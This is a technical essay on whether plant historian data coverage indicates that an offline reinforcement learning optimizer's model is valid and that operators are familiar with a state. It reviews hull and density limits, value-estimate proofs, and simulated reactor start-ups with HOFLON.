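# Plant historian coverage as evidence of model validity and of operator familiarity

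## What a plant historian records and why its coverage is read in two ways

A plant historian is a database that stores time-stamped measurements, setpoints and controller outputs from an industrial plant, often for many years. Refineries, chemical works, paper mills and power stations keep historians to satisfy record-keeping rules and to let engineers review past trends. More recently, engineers have begun to use the stored data to train optimizers, software that chooses setpoints or control moves to improve an economic or technical objective, such as energy use per tonne of product. Designers often confine an optimizer to operating states with good coverage, meaning that the historian holds plenty of data at or near those states, because the optimizer's learned model may be wrong elsewhere.

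The same limit may well be a poor guide to where operators would know what to do if the software failed. Years of historian data around a state are easily taken as a sign that people have run the plant there, but that depends on whether operators or automatic controls were moving the valves when the data was stored.

### Control loops, modes and the software above them

A continuous process plant turns feed into product around the clock. Its automation consists largely of control loops, which NIST, the US standards agency, describes in its 2023 guide to industrial control system security. A sensor measures a physical property, a controller compares the measurement with a target (the setpoint) and computes a correction, and an actuator such as a valve makes the correction. Operators watch the loops on screens in a control room and can change the setpoints from there.

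Each loop has a mode, which determines what the operator does. Lipták (2015), in *Béla Lipták defines 5 levels of process control*, explains the modes on a heat exchanger in which steam warms a stream of water. In manual, the operator watches the temperature of the outgoing water and throttles the steam by hand. In automatic, a temperature controller throttles the steam, and the operator supplies only the setpoint. In cascade, the temperature controller sends a setpoint to a second controller instead of moving the valve itself. The second controller regulates the steam flow and can correct a drop in steam pressure before the water cools. On the controllers that Rockwell Automation's *Operating Modes* describes, either an operator or a program can select the mode.

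Switching a control loop between automatic and manual takes skill, because the person doing it has to know something about the neighbouring loops. Lipták's temperature controller sums its error over time and uses the sum in its correction. If someone puts the steam-flow controller in manual, the temperature controller keeps summing an error it can no longer correct, until its output reaches the limit. Returning the steam-flow controller to automatic then causes a large upset, unless engineers have built in logic that stops the summing.

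Model predictive control (MPC) is software that sits above the loops. It uses a model of the process to predict the plant's response over some horizon, solves for the best sequence of moves, and repeats the calculation as new measurements arrive. *A Survey and Tutorial of Reinforcement Learning Methods in Process Systems Engineering* (Bloor, del Rio Chanona and colleagues, 2025) places regulatory control, which holds variables at their setpoints, at the foundation of the hierarchy, and above it a layer that adjusts the setpoints for economic reasons. Each added layer leaves the operator with less direct control. An operator running a single automatic loop still picks the setpoint, but when an optimizer is added, software picks that too and the operator mostly watches.

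### What the historian keeps

A plant historian stores operators' actions as well as measurements. *Workflow mining of operator audit trails*, by Schmidt, Gärtler and colleagues at the automation company ABB, uses a copy of the historian from a medium-sized power plant. The historian held 8,000 signals, and the plant generated roughly 80 million events a year. These events included an audit trail of what operators had done through the control system: setpoint changes, valves opened and closed, equipment started and stopped. The researchers say that plants seldom process this part of the data any further.

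A historian also does not keep every reading. AVEVA, which supplies the PI data archive, documents a method called swinging-door compression, in which the archive discards any value that interpolation between stored neighbours can reproduce. A temperature that stays flat for a week may leave a handful of points, while one that fluctuates for an hour may leave hundreds. Anyone who measures coverage by counting stored points will therefore give too much weight to periods of fluctuation, unless they first rebuild the signal at regular intervals. Thornhill, Choudhury and Shah (2004) studied the wider effects of compression on data analysis in *The impact of compression on data-driven process analyses*, and Faqehi, Alhuraib and colleagues (2025) returned to the subject at the oil company Saudi Aramco in *The Impact of Data Compression in Real-Time and Historical Data Acquisition Systems*.

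Engineers then remove more data. The trade magazine Control Global points out that someone has to clean the data before training a model, or at least flag the periods that training should ignore. Those periods can include hours that a crew remembers very well.

### Why an optimizer stays near the data

In reinforcement learning, software learns a policy, which is a rule that assigns an action to each state, by trying actions and collecting rewards. According to *Safe Deployment of Offline Reinforcement Learning via Input Convex Action Correction* (2025), safety and cost both rule out putting a partly trained agent on a production plant. Offline reinforcement learning instead uses only recorded data, which Bloor and colleagues describe as a fixed collection of transitions, each consisting of a state, an action, the resulting cost or reward, and the next state. The behaviour policy is whatever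 produced the recorded actions. Durkin, Stolte and Mercangöz (2025) note in *HOFLON* that it could be any combination of manual operation and supervisory control.

The trouble starts with actions that the data do not contain. Many methods learn a function $Q(s,a)$, the total future reward to expect after taking action $a$ in state $s$. They fit it by pulling each $Q(s,a)$ towards

$$r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a'),$$

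where $r$ is the recorded reward, $s'$ is the next state, and $\gamma$, a number below 1, gives later rewards less weight. The maximum runs over every possible action $a'$, including actions that nobody took in $s'$. For those, $Q$ is an extrapolation. Some extrapolations come out too high, and a maximum seeks out exactly the ones that do. The inflated value then enters the estimate for the preceding state, and so on backwards. Software that could experiment would try the overrated action, get a poor result and correct its estimate. Offline, the correction never comes.

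HOFLON, the controller that Durkin and colleagues built for start-ups and changes of product grade, avoids the backward spread by fitting $Q$ to the returns that past runs obtained. But it still searches for the highest-scoring action at every step, so it can choose one whose score is too high.

A follow-up study, *Uncertainty-Aware Hybrid Offline Reinforcement Learning with Online Action Selection* (Chan, Evripidou and colleagues, 2026), used 100 logged start-ups of a simulated polymerisation reactor. The controller may set the coolant anywhere from 280 to 400 K, but in all 100 start-ups it stayed between 340.1 and 344.4 K, under 4% of the permitted range. A model trained on those runs has no data on coolant at 300 K, but an unrestricted search would still consider that temperature. Designers therefore add a support constraint, a rule that forbids or penalises states or actions the recorded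 data do not cover. In this simulation, 13 of 15 start-ups failed when one version of the controller did not account for its own uncertainty, and none failed when that version used the heaviest penalty tested.

### One statistic, two claims

Good historian coverage of a state is some evidence that the model is accurate there. It is also taken, less explicitly, as evidence that the plant's operators have run the plant in that state and could do so again. This second reading comes partly from vocabulary. Chan and colleagues call state-action pairs "unfamiliar" when they are unlike the training data, but a plant manager who hears that an optimizer avoids unfamiliar states could reasonably think this means states unfamiliar to the operators.

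Some of the literature suggests more directly that historian data can preserve what operators know. Durkin and colleagues observe that a few expert operators, now retiring, have long run start-ups and grade changes by hand. They write that offline reinforcement learning promises to "capture—and even surpass—human expertise" by mining the logs. Schmidt and colleagues conclude that historian data can preserve operational knowledge for future reuse. Imubit, which sells optimizers, proposes in *Five ways industrial AI learns from expert operators* that a historian can serve as "institutional memory" when veterans leave. That version claims to recover only part of what an experienced operator knows, but in another version Imubit promises that "nothing is lost".

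These claims have some merit where operators carried out the start-ups by hand, because the logs then record their moves and a model can learn from them. Bloor and colleagues mention a distillation column whose controller learned from records with the stepwise actions typical of manual operation. But they also mention a photobioreactor (a vessel for growing algae) whose controller learned from the output of an ordinary automatic loop. Those data contain no operator's expertise in temperature, pH or anything else beyond what went into tuning the loop. Durkin and colleagues also used simple automatic controllers, some tuned cautiously and some aggressively, to generate the logs for both of their simulated plants, so the best past run that HOFLON beat on average was a controller's run. The result shows improvement on logged behaviour but leaves open how much human know-how such a method can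 extract.

The two readings are easy to confuse because the standard data format records each transition's state, action, reward and next state, but not who or what acted. Coverage computed from transitions is therefore the same whether a veteran, a trainee or a temperature controller adjusted the coolant.

Treating captured expertise as a sign of familiarity has a more basic problem. People want to mine the historian because the operators who produced the data are leaving. If a retired operator's skill survives only in a model, the present crew won't have it when they must run the plant without the software. ABB's "Augmented Operator" tries to return this knowledge to people by turning logged interventions into written workflows that novices can follow. These may help a good deal in situations that recur, but following a workflow is still different from having held the reactor steady oneself.

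### Valid or not, familiar or not

Two definitions keep the claims apart. The model-valid region is the set of states and actions in which the learned model's error is acceptably small:

$$M = \{(s,a) : |\hat f(s,a) - f(s,a)| \le \varepsilon\},$$

where $\hat f$ is the model's prediction, $f$ is what the plant would really do, and $\varepsilon$ is the error that the designers will tolerate. The operator-familiar region, $F$, is the set of states that present operators have controlled themselves, recently enough and with enough feedback to do so again. Coverage is neither of these. It is a property of the stored data, and at best it is evidence about $M$ or about $F$.

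The two regions also change for different reasons. An operator's retirement can shrink $F$ immediately without changing $M$. A new catalyst can make the old model outdated within days, while an experienced crew may adapt within hours or may not adapt. A hypothetical polymer plant provides an example state for each combination of inside or outside $F$ and $M$.

| | Present operators have run it | Present operators have not run it |
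|---|---|---|
| **Model accurate** | Production at the usual rate. Every month the crew sets the coolant by hand for a few hours while technicians recalibrate an analyser. | Production at a high rate that MPC has held for four years. The crew has watched it on screen and has never moved the coolant there. |
| **Model inaccurate** | Restart after cleaning, which the crew does by hand several times a year. Engineers left those periods out of the training data. | Full production with the coolant at 300 K. The equipment permits it, and neither a person nor a controller has tried it. |

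The high production rate is the worrying case. If the MPC moved the coolant often enough at that rate for a model to learn its effect, coverage is excellent, the model predicts well, and a support constraint allows the optimizer to operate there. Yet the present crew may have no feel for how sharply the reactor responds at that rate. Imubit describes its product as writing new setpoints minute by minute while the operator moves "from manual controller to supervisor". Each month of running this way adds data to the historian but gives operators no hands-on practice, so coverage can rise while familiarity declines.

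The restart after cleaning is the reverse case, because a coverage rule keeps the optimizer out of a state that the crew handles well. Usually the plant only misses a chance to save money. The restriction could matter more in an upset, when the best state to fall back to may be one that the crew knows how to run manually but the optimizer's limits exclude.

Operators can also be familiar with individual plant states without being familiar with a route between them. Chan and colleagues point out that their controller chooses afresh at each step, so it can combine actions from different historical runs and do better than any of them. The historian can therefore have good coverage of every step of a start-up even though no operator, past or present, has carried out the whole sequence.

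### When the operator takes over

Plants have to be ready for a takeover, the moment when an operator takes control from an automatic system. NIST advises designing control systems to degrade gracefully, from full automation to emergency operation with operators more involved, and then to manual operation with no automation.

The accuracy of the optimizer's model protects the plant only until an operator takes over, because after that nothing uses the model's predictions. The outcome then depends on whether the operator can hold the state the optimizer left behind, or can move the plant from there to one they can hold. Schmidt and colleagues describe operators switching to manual to counteract abnormal situations, so the plant has often begun to drift before the operator intervenes.

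If the MPC in the imaginary polymer plant fails at the high production rate just as the feed composition shifts, the operator has to choose a coolant temperature while the reactor gives off more heat than they have ever controlled by hand. They should probably cut the feed and return to the usual rate, where the monthly practice applies. Returning takes the plant through a transient, a period between steady states. The farther the optimizer has moved the plant from the usual rate, the longer the operator has to control it in states they have only watched.

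## What hull and density limits guarantee about a model

An optimizer's limits determine how far it can take a plant from the states its operators have run by hand. But designers choose those limits with model error in mind, and the supporting proofs are about errors in predictions and in estimated value.

### How an optimizer finds a model's errors

Suppose a model predicts the hourly profit $\hat f(x)$ at an operating point $x$, and write $\hat f(x) = f(x) + e(x)$, where $f(x)$ is the true profit and $e(x)$ is the model's error. The optimizer picks the point $\hat x$ with the highest prediction. Call the truly best point $x^*$. Then $\hat f(\hat x) \ge \hat f(x^*)$, because the optimizer preferred $\hat x$, and $f(\hat x) \le f(x^*)$, because no point is better than $x^*$. Subtracting one inequality from the other gives

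$$e(\hat x) \ge e(x^*).$$

So the model overrates the chosen point at least as much as it overrates the truly best one. Even if the errors at any fixed point average zero, the error at the chosen point usually averages above zero. This bias grows with the number of points searched. With 100 equally profitable points and independent, normally distributed errors, the model overrates the chosen point by about 2.5 standard deviations of the error on average. With 1,000 points, it does so by about 3.2, even though the model is just as accurate at each point.

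Plants add a further difficulty because the solutions of optimization problems often lie at the extremes of what the constraints allow, and models tend to be least accurate far from their data (Maragno, Wiberg and colleagues, 2021, *Mixed-Integer Optimization with Constraint Learning*). In *Modeling Design and Control Problems Involving Neural Network Surrogates*, Yang, Balaprakash and Leyffer (2021) used a neural network trained on 64 car trips of 25 minutes each to search for the engine and driving pattern with the lowest emissions. The optimizer returned an engine with negative emissions. They fixed the problem by keeping the inputs within the convex hull, the smallest convex region that contains every data point. Keeping each input within its recorded range had not been enough.

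In Q-learning the same selection happens at every step, because each update uses the highest estimated value among the next actions. Suppose the most overrated unrecorded action always adds an error $b$ to whatever inflation $u$ the recorded values already carry. The estimates then settle where $u = \gamma(u + b)$, which gives

$$u = \frac{\gamma b}{1-\gamma}.$$

If $\gamma = 0.99$, the final inflation is 99 times the error $b$ that a single step introduces. A support constraint reduces $b$ by shrinking the set of actions over which the maximum is taken.

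### Six limits and the reasons for them

In the table below, $x_i$ is a recorded point, either a state or a state together with an action. The estimated data density is $\hat p$, and $N(s,a)$ is the number of times action $a$ appears in state $s$. An autoencoder is a network with an encoder $E$ that compresses the input to a few numbers and a decoder $D$ that rebuilds the input from them. A Gaussian process is a model that returns a standard deviation $\sigma(x)$ with each prediction.

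| Limit | The optimizer may use $x$ if | Why the error should be small there |
|---|---|---|
| Box bounds | $\min_i x_{ij} \le x_j \le \max_i x_{ij}$ for every variable $j$ | Each variable stays within its recorded range |
| Convex hull | $x = \sum_i \lambda_i x_i$ with $\lambda_i \ge 0$ and $\sum_i \lambda_i = 1$ | The model interpolates between records |
| Nearest-neighbour distance | $\min_i \lVert x - x_i \rVert \le r$ | Neither plant nor model changes much over a short distance |
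| Density or count threshold | $\hat p(x) \ge b$, or $N(s,a) \ge n$ | Many nearby records average out the noise |
| Autoencoder reconstruction error | $\lVert x - D(E(x)) \rVert^2 \le \tau$ | The variables keep the correlations they had in the data |
| Gaussian-process standard deviation | $\sigma(x) \le \sigma_{\max}$ | The model's own estimate of its error is small |

The nearest-neighbour limit has the simplest justification, and writing it out shows what any of the six would need in order to guarantee accuracy. Suppose that moving a distance $d$ changes the model's prediction by at most $\hat L d$ and the plant's true response by at most $L d$. If $x_i$ is the nearest record to $x$, at distance $d$, then

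$$|\hat f(x) - f(x)| \le |\hat f(x_i) - f(x_i)| + (\hat L + L)\,d.$$

Engineers can check the model at the record by comparing its prediction with the stored measurement, and they can calculate $\hat L$ from the model. But $L$ is a property of the plant, and they can estimate it from the data only roughly where records are dense and hardly at all where records are missing. The guarantee is therefore only as reliable as what they know from physics or experience about sharp changes nearby.

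A Gaussian process puts this knowledge into a kernel $k$, a function that specifies how similar the plant's responses should be at two points. Its standard deviation comes from

$$\sigma^2(x) = k(x,x) - k_x^{\top}(K + \sigma_n^2 I)^{-1} k_x,$$

where $K$ holds the similarities among the records, $k_x$ holds the similarities between $x$ and each record, and $\sigma_n$ is the measurement noise. Once an engineer has fixed the kernel and the noise level, the measured outputs play no part in this formula. It depends only on where the records lie. If the kernel describes the plant well, $\sigma$ is an honest error estimate, but a plant that behaves erratically between two records gets the same $\sigma$ as one that behaves smoothly.

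The case for autoencoders is more empirical. A network trained on plant data learns, for instance, that steam flow rises with load, and it usually reconstructs a point badly if the point breaks that pattern. But it can also reconstruct well some points unlike any in its training data. HOFLON penalises departures from a learned data region of this general kind, while DeepThermal, which tunes combustion in coal-fired power stations, filters by data density.

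### The convex hull and its gaps

Courrieu (1994) proposed the hull for neural networks in *Three algorithms for estimating the domain of validity of feedforward neural networks*. In *The validity domain of hybrid models and its application in process optimization*, Kahrs and Marquardt (2007) used it to optimize processes with models that combined physical equations and learned parts. They wrote the hull as linear inequalities, $Ax + b \le 0$, one for each face. The number of faces can grow very rapidly as variables are added, so Maragno and colleagues use the weighted-average form in the table and let the solver choose the weights $\lambda_i$.

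The hull was a response to the weakness of box bounds, which were still the usual choice according to *Obey validity limits of data-driven models* (Schweidtmann, Weber and colleagues, 2020). A box works when engineers can simulate every combination of inputs on a grid, but data from a working plant seldom fill a box because many of the variables move together.

How much a hull reduces error compared with a box varies widely. In *An Extended Validity Domain for Constraint Learning*, Zhu and Burer (2025) ran 37,800 experiments on seven known test functions and measured the gap between predicted and true values at the point the optimizer chose. When they sampled the data evenly, the hull's median error ranged from 61% of the box's error on one function to 100% on another. When they concentrated the data around the true optimum, the hull did slightly worse than the box on one function. They got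 lower errors on most functions by building the hull from inputs and outcomes together, which also requires the predicted outcome to be a weighted average of recorded outcomes.

Being inside the hull may mean little, as a hypothetical plant shows. The plant has run for years in only two ways, at 50% load and 180 °C or at 100% load and 220 °C. It shuts down between these campaigns, and engineers leave the shutdowns and start-ups out of the training data. Records scatter around each operating point by about 2.5 percentage points of load and 2 °C. Box bounds would allow the plant to run at 50% load and 220 °C, which is far from any data. The hull excludes that combination but includes 75% load at 200 °C, the midpoint between the two operating points, where the plant has never run. If a second feed pump has to start at 70% load, a model that fits both campaigns well will predict smoothly across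 the pump start, which is missing from its training data.

A density threshold can exclude the midpoint, but this depends on how the engineer estimates density. Rescale the two variables so that the campaigns lie at $(0,0)$ and $(1,1)$, each with a scatter of 0.05 in both directions. A common estimate places a small bell curve of width $h$ on every record and adds them up:

$$\hat p(x) = \frac{1}{2\pi h^2 N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \exp\left(-\frac{\lVert x - x_i\rVert^2}{2h^2}\right).$$

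With $h = 0.1$, the density at the midpoint is about four billionths of the density at the centre of either campaign, so any sensible threshold rules the midpoint out. With the same records but the smoothing parameter raised to $h = 0.5$, the ratio is about 73%, because the bell curves from the two campaigns overlap in the middle. A threshold set at half the density at the campaign centres would then let the optimizer choose the midpoint.

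Schweidtmann and colleagues deal with gaps of this kind in two stages. They first analyse the shape of the data by drawing circles around the records and letting them grow. Separate clusters show up as groups of circles that take a long time to merge, and holes as empty areas that take a long time to fill. If they find either, they replace the hull with a one-class support vector machine, a classifier that learns a boundary around the data. It allows a point when

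$$\sum_i \alpha_i \exp\left(-\kappa \lVert x_i - x\rVert^2\right) \ge \rho,$$

where only records on or outside the boundary have a weight $\alpha_i$ above zero, and $\kappa$ and $\rho$ control how closely the boundary follows the data.

One of their tests closely resembles the two-campaign plant. The data formed two separate circles, and a neural network learned the function that the optimizer had to minimise. When the optimizer was confined to the hull, it chose a point between the circles, where the network predicted $-5.1$ and was wrong by 3.65. When the classifier set the limit, the optimizer stayed at a circle and the error was 0.01. On a banana-shaped dataset, the error was 8.52 with the hull and 0.11 with the classifier. The shape analysis found nothing unusual about the banana, because a curved cluster has neither a hole nor a separate part, so the two-stage method would have assigned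 it the hull despite the larger error. Schweidtmann and colleagues acknowledge that their analysis can identify only some of the cases in which a hull is inadequate.

They also found several long-lasting holes and a separate cluster in about 10,000 records from a sulphur recovery unit in Priolo, Italy. They had no physical model of the unit, so they could not check how a controller would behave in those holes. Some holes in plant data may exist because experienced operators avoid certain conditions, such as a speed at which a compressor vibrates. The hull would still include those conditions.

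The classifier can exclude states in which operators run the plant by hand. Its user sets the maximum share of records it may treat as outliers, which Schweidtmann and colleagues set at 3% in their two-dimensional tests. In a plant where manual start-ups make up 1% of the records, that setting could leave every start-up outside the boundary.

### Why few points lie inside the hull in many dimensions

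A hull tends to include too much when there are only two variables, but when there are roughly 100 or more, a new sample may almost never fall inside the hull of the existing ones. Zhu and Burer cite Balestriero, Pesenti and LeCun (2021), who argue the latter point in *Learning in High Dimension Always Amounts to Extrapolation*.

With many variables, a new point can lie outside the hull of the old records even when it comes from the same distribution. Suppose there are 100 independent variables, each normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. A new point typically lies about $\sqrt{100} = 10$ units from the average. Along the direction of that point, the old records' positions are normally distributed with standard deviation 1, so the largest among ten million records will be a little above 5. A plane perpendicular to that direction at distance 7 therefore separates the new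 point from every record, which puts it outside the hull. Box bounds would almost certainly accept the same point.

Physical laws and control loops tie many plant variables together, so the effective number of dimensions is smaller than the number of signals. But models of dynamic processes also need past values as inputs. Schweidtmann and colleagues turned five measurements at the sulphur unit into 20 inputs by including three earlier readings of each.

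Maragno and colleagues respond by allowing points up to a distance $\varepsilon$ outside the hull, which gives the optimizer more room. But when Zhu and Burer enlarged a hull built from inputs and outcomes together, the error at the chosen point usually grew with $\varepsilon$. The argument from interpolation doesn't cover points outside the original hull, so the case for trusting the model there rests on their distance from the data.

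### What the proofs about value estimates cover

Work on offline reinforcement learning has tried to establish where a learned value function deserves trust. Li, Zhan and colleagues (2022), in *When Data Geometry Meets Deep Function*, begin with a simulated agent that moves along a line and earns more as it nears one end. They trained neural networks to estimate $Q$ from datasets with different gaps, and found low errors inside the hull of the recorded state-action pairs or close to its edge. They then prove a result about an unrecorded pair $x$ whose nearest record $x_i$ lies at distance $d$:

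$$|Q_\theta(x) - Q_\theta(x_i)| \le C\left(\sqrt{\min(\lVert x\rVert, \lVert x_i\rVert)}\,\sqrt{d} + 2d\right),$$

where $Q_\theta$ is the network's estimate and $C$ is a constant. The proof assumes a network with two layers, infinitely many units and infinitesimally small training steps. Li and colleagues accept that real networks differ from this.

The inequality compares two outputs of the same network and does not involve the true value. To conclude that the estimate at $x$ is accurate, we would also need to know that the network is right at $x_i$ and that the true value changes little between $x_i$ and $x$. The nearest-neighbour bound has the same gap, because $L$ was unknown.

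The inequality in the proof holds both inside and outside the hull, and being inside only means that $d$ cannot exceed the diameter of the dataset. In the two-campaign plant, the midpoint is inside the hull but more than 0.5 from the nearest record, while a point just outside the hull beside one campaign might be 0.05 away and would then have a tighter bound.

Their algorithm, DOGE, does not compute a hull. It trains a function $g(s,a)$ to predict the average distance between action $a$ and the actions recorded in state $s$, and keeps the policy's average $g$ below a threshold $G$. Li and colleagues show that outside the hull this pushes the policy back towards the data. Inside, it may hardly restrict the policy at all. Suppose that in some state the recorded coolant setting was 0 half the time and 1 the other half. For any setting $a$ between them, the average distance is

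$$\tfrac{1}{2}a + \tfrac{1}{2}(1-a) = \tfrac{1}{2},$$

which is also the average distance at the recorded settings. If $G$ equals the average of $g$ over the data, as in DOGE, the untried setting of 0.5 passes.

Interpolating across a gap can still work well. Li and colleagues deleted two small patches of data along the route a simulated ant must take through a maze. Three established methods then performed much worse, while DOGE still performed well. The maze floor is presumably much the same inside the deleted patches as beside them, whereas in a plant, a pump may switch on or off within the gap. Li and colleagues also bound how far DOGE's policy can fall short of the best one, but their bound multiplies the fitting error by a factor that includes $2\gamma/(1-\gamma)^2$, or about 20,000 when $\gamma = 0.99$. The bound may help in comparing algorithms, but it is far too loose to certify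 a controller.

Yao, Lei and colleagues (2025), in *Offline RL with Smooth OOD Generalization in Convex Hull and Its Neighborhood*, extend the region to include a band around the hull, no wider than the hull's diameter. They offer two "safety guarantees" for it. The first extends DOGE's inequality to the band. The second is that a continuous $Q$ network is uniformly continuous on the region, so a small enough change in the input cannot cause a large change in the estimate, wherever in the region it happens. Any continuous function has this property on any closed and bounded set, so the second guarantee would hold equally well over the plant's entire permitted range, including parts with no data.

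Yao and colleagues propose an update that pulls the value of an unrecorded action towards the value of a recorded neighbour. In practice, they add noise to recorded actions and train the network to give nearly the same value. They prove that, for recorded pairs, the usual update from a finite dataset is close to the exact one. The proof again assumes DOGE's idealised network. It also assumes that the learned policy $\pi$ stays close to the behaviour policy $\mu$, with a Kullback–Leibler divergence (a measure of how much two probability distributions differ) of at most $\varepsilon$ in both directions. Extending the result to unrecorded actions requires the true value to be continuous too, but they prove continuity only for the network. In a plant with an automatic trip, one more degree can shut the reactor down, so the true value may drop abruptly.

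Yao and colleagues tested their method on a simulated double pendulum. In the two common states they examined, their network's estimated values were closer than a standard method's to the returns obtained by running the simulation, particularly for actions with little data. But safety here means that estimates at unrecorded points stay close to estimates at recorded ones. A reactor could exceed its pressure limit inside the region without contradicting either guarantee.

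### Thresholds, and returning to the recorded policy

Record counts offer a different kind of assurance, because the error of an average over $n$ independent outcomes of the same action in the same state shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{n}$. Plant records often don't meet those conditions. A week of steady running yields 10,080 one-minute records. These can pass almost any threshold but may amount to little more than one observation, and they show almost nothing about what happens when someone moves the valve. Exact repeats are also rare with continuous variables, so engineers have to group similar points. Dividing each of 20 inputs into ten intervals makes $10^{20}$ cells, nearly all of them empty.

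Lee, Kaisare and Lee (2006) brought density limits into process control in *Choice of approximator and design of penalty function*. They learned the future cost of each state from stored operating data and added a penalty wherever the estimated data density fell below a set level. The penalty grows as the data become sparser, so the controller can still enter a sparse region if the predicted benefit is large enough.

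Liu, Swaminathan and colleagues (2020), in *Provably good batch off-policy reinforcement learning without great exploration*, use a hard cut-off. They define $\zeta(s,a)$ as 1 if the estimated density of the pair, $\hat\mu(s,a)$, is at least $b$, and as 0 otherwise. The update then becomes

$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow r + \gamma \max_{a'} \zeta(s',a')\,Q(s',a').$$

Liu and colleagues assume that rewards are never negative, so a state-action pair whose density is below the threshold $b$ gets the lowest possible value. They use the joint density of state and action, which matters in rare states. If a plant entered some state once and the operator opened a valve, that action was taken 100% of the time in that state, but there is only one record of what followed. A rule based on how often operators chose the action in that state would allow it, while Liu and colleagues' rule would probably reject it.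 They prove that, given enough data, the learned policy does nearly as well as the best policy that keeps to pairs above the threshold. Lowering $b$ admits more policies but weakens this guarantee.

In *Safe Policy Improvement with Baseline Bootstrapping* (2019), Laroche, Trichelair and Tachet des Combes do something else with thin data. Their method, SPIBB, returns to the recorded policy:

$$\pi(a \mid s) = \mu(a \mid s) \quad \text{whenever } N(s,a) < n.$$

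The remaining probability goes to whichever well-recorded action looks best. Suppose the data for some state contain action A 900 times, B 95 times and C 5 times, and $n$ is 50. SPIBB still chooses C 0.5% of the time and gives the other 99.5% to A or B. For plants with finitely many states and actions, Laroche and colleagues prove that with high probability the new policy is worse than the old one by at most a margin that shrinks as $1/\sqrt{n}$, so halving the margin requires quadrupling $n$.

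At the midpoint of the two-campaign plant the count is zero, so SPIBB would keep the recorded policy there. But the data contain no example of what that policy would have done at that point, so someone would have to supply the old control rules or guess them.

### When closeness to the data means closeness to human practice

These limits, like coverage itself, do not depend on whether an operator or a controller acted. If we labelled each record "operator" or "controller" and then swapped the labels, every allowed region and every bound above would stay the same. A density that gave extra weight to human experience would depend on the labels, but it would be a different measure.

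A good objection to this is that keeping the learned policy close to the behaviour policy also keeps it close to what happened in the plant. Because people ran the plant, human practice might enter through the actions themselves, without any labels.

To see when this works, write the recorded policy in a given state as a mixture, $\mu = w\,\mu_H + (1-w)\,\mu_C$, where $\mu_H$ is what operators did, $\mu_C$ is what controllers did and $w$ is the operators' share of the records. Let $\mathrm{TV}$ be the total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that two policies give to any set of actions. It runs from 0 for identical policies to 1 for policies with no action in common. Then

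$$\mathrm{TV}(\pi,\mu_H) \le \mathrm{TV}(\pi,\mu) + (1-w)\,\mathrm{TV}(\mu_C,\mu_H).$$

Yao and colleagues' closeness assumption limits $\mathrm{TV}(\pi,\mu)$ to $\sqrt{\varepsilon/2}$, which is 0.1 when $\varepsilon = 0.02$. If operators made 95% of the recorded moves in that state, the learned policy is within 0.15 of human practice, even if the controllers behaved quite differently. If operators made only 5% of the moves, the bound is 1.05, which is uninformative because total variation cannot exceed 1. A useful bound is still possible if controllers and operators made similar moves, but operators' moves could resemble the policy's even if they had never controlled that state.

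Hull and density limits restrict which actions the policy may use but not how often it uses them, so they do not support the objection even when $w$ is 1. An operator may have taken some action 2% of the time, perhaps only in emergencies. If that is enough to pass the threshold, the optimizer can take the action every time, and the policy's distance from human practice is then 0.98.

A policy that stays close to operator behavior at each step can still diverge from it over a long run. If a policy has a 1% chance per minute of departing from what an operator would have done, it has about a 63% chance of departing at least once within 100 minutes. After that, the plant may be in a state where operators rarely acted, and $w$ must be estimated again for that state.

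The objection is strongest for procedures that the present crew carries out by hand, such as a recipe-driven start-up they repeat every month. If the constraint limits how often the policy departs from the crew's choices, and the records come from recent runs, staying near the data should keep the optimizer near things the crew knows how to do. It also matters whether the optimizer acts on setpoints or valves. In a plant where operators choose the setpoints and automatic loops move the valves, an optimizer that stays near the recorded setpoints stays near human decisions. But an operator who has chosen a reactor's temperature setpoint for twenty years may know very well which temperatures suit which products and still have little practice holding any of them with the coolant valve.

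## Offline reinforcement learning on process data in simulations and in working plants

The proofs don't establish how far a learned controller departs from its training data when it runs a process, or how much this matters. Simulations are useful for studying both because researchers can let a reactor overheat as many times as they need and then check which of the reactor's states were missing from the records.

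### How HOFLON chooses an action

Durkin and colleagues tested HOFLON on a simulated one-cubic-metre tank reactor, in which a monomer turns into polymer and gives off heat. The tank starts at 350 K with no initiator, the chemical that sets off the reaction. The controller has to raise the polymer concentration to 100 kg per cubic metre while keeping the temperature at 350 K. It sets the initiator feed and the coolant temperature every 30 minutes for 100 hours.

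HOFLON first learns a critic, a model that scores actions. For each logged step $k$, it adds up the rewards that followed:

$$G_k = \sum_{j \ge 0} \gamma^j r_{k+j}, \qquad \gamma = 0.9.$$

The reward is high when the reactor is near its targets or moving towards them. With $\gamma$ at 0.9, a reward five hours away counts for about a third as much as an immediate one. An ensemble of 1,600 decision trees learns to predict $G_k$ from the state, the distance to each target, the accumulated errors and the action. Its prediction, $\hat Q$, estimates the return if the controller takes one new action and the plant is then run as it was in the past.

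HOFLON also trains an autoencoder on the logged state-action pairs and uses its reconstruction error $\phi(s,a)$ as a penalty. At every step, the controller searches for

$$a_k = \arg\max_a \left[\hat Q(s_k,a) - \lambda_1\,\phi(s_k,a) - \lambda_2 \lVert a - a_{k-1}\rVert^2\right].$$

The last term discourages abrupt moves, and the weights $\lambda_1$ and $\lambda_2$ set the strength of each penalty. The search takes about a quarter of a second. HOFLON repeats the search half an hour later with new measurements, but it learns nothing further while running the plant.

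Across 100 simulated start-ups, HOFLON averaged a total reward of 13,044, compared with 10,135 for the logged runs and 10,583 for implicit Q-learning, an established offline method that never evaluates an action missing from the data. In a second test, a grade change on a simulated paper machine, HOFLON kept the paper's ash and moisture closer to target than the logged runs had, but its weight was slightly further off.

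Two automatic controllers produced all 100 logged start-ups, so the comparison does not support Durkin and colleagues' suggestion that HOFLON could automate such transitions "beyond current expert capability". Both were PI (proportional-integral) controllers, which correct in proportion to the current error and its running sum. One adjusted the initiator feed in response to the polymer error, and the other adjusted the coolant in response to the temperature error. Before each run, the researchers multiplied the controllers' gains, which set how strongly they correct, by random factors between 0.3 and 1, so the logs contain only stronger and weaker versions of a single strategy. An experienced operator might have started cooling before the heat built up, or held back the initiator until the temperature settled.

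### Good control with thin coverage

In their follow-up, Chan and colleagues removed the autoencoder penalty to see what it contributed, and then replaced both of HOFLON's models with a single Gaussian process. The new controller maximises $\mu - \kappa\sigma$ minus the same penalty on abrupt moves, where $\mu$ is the predicted return and $\sigma$ is its standard deviation. A larger $\kappa$ penalises uncertain actions more. Chan and colleagues trained five versions of each critic and ran each version with the same three sequences of measurement noise, giving 15 start-ups per controller. They counted a start-up as failed if its total reward was below 6,000. Four of the 100 logged start-ups also fail by this rule.

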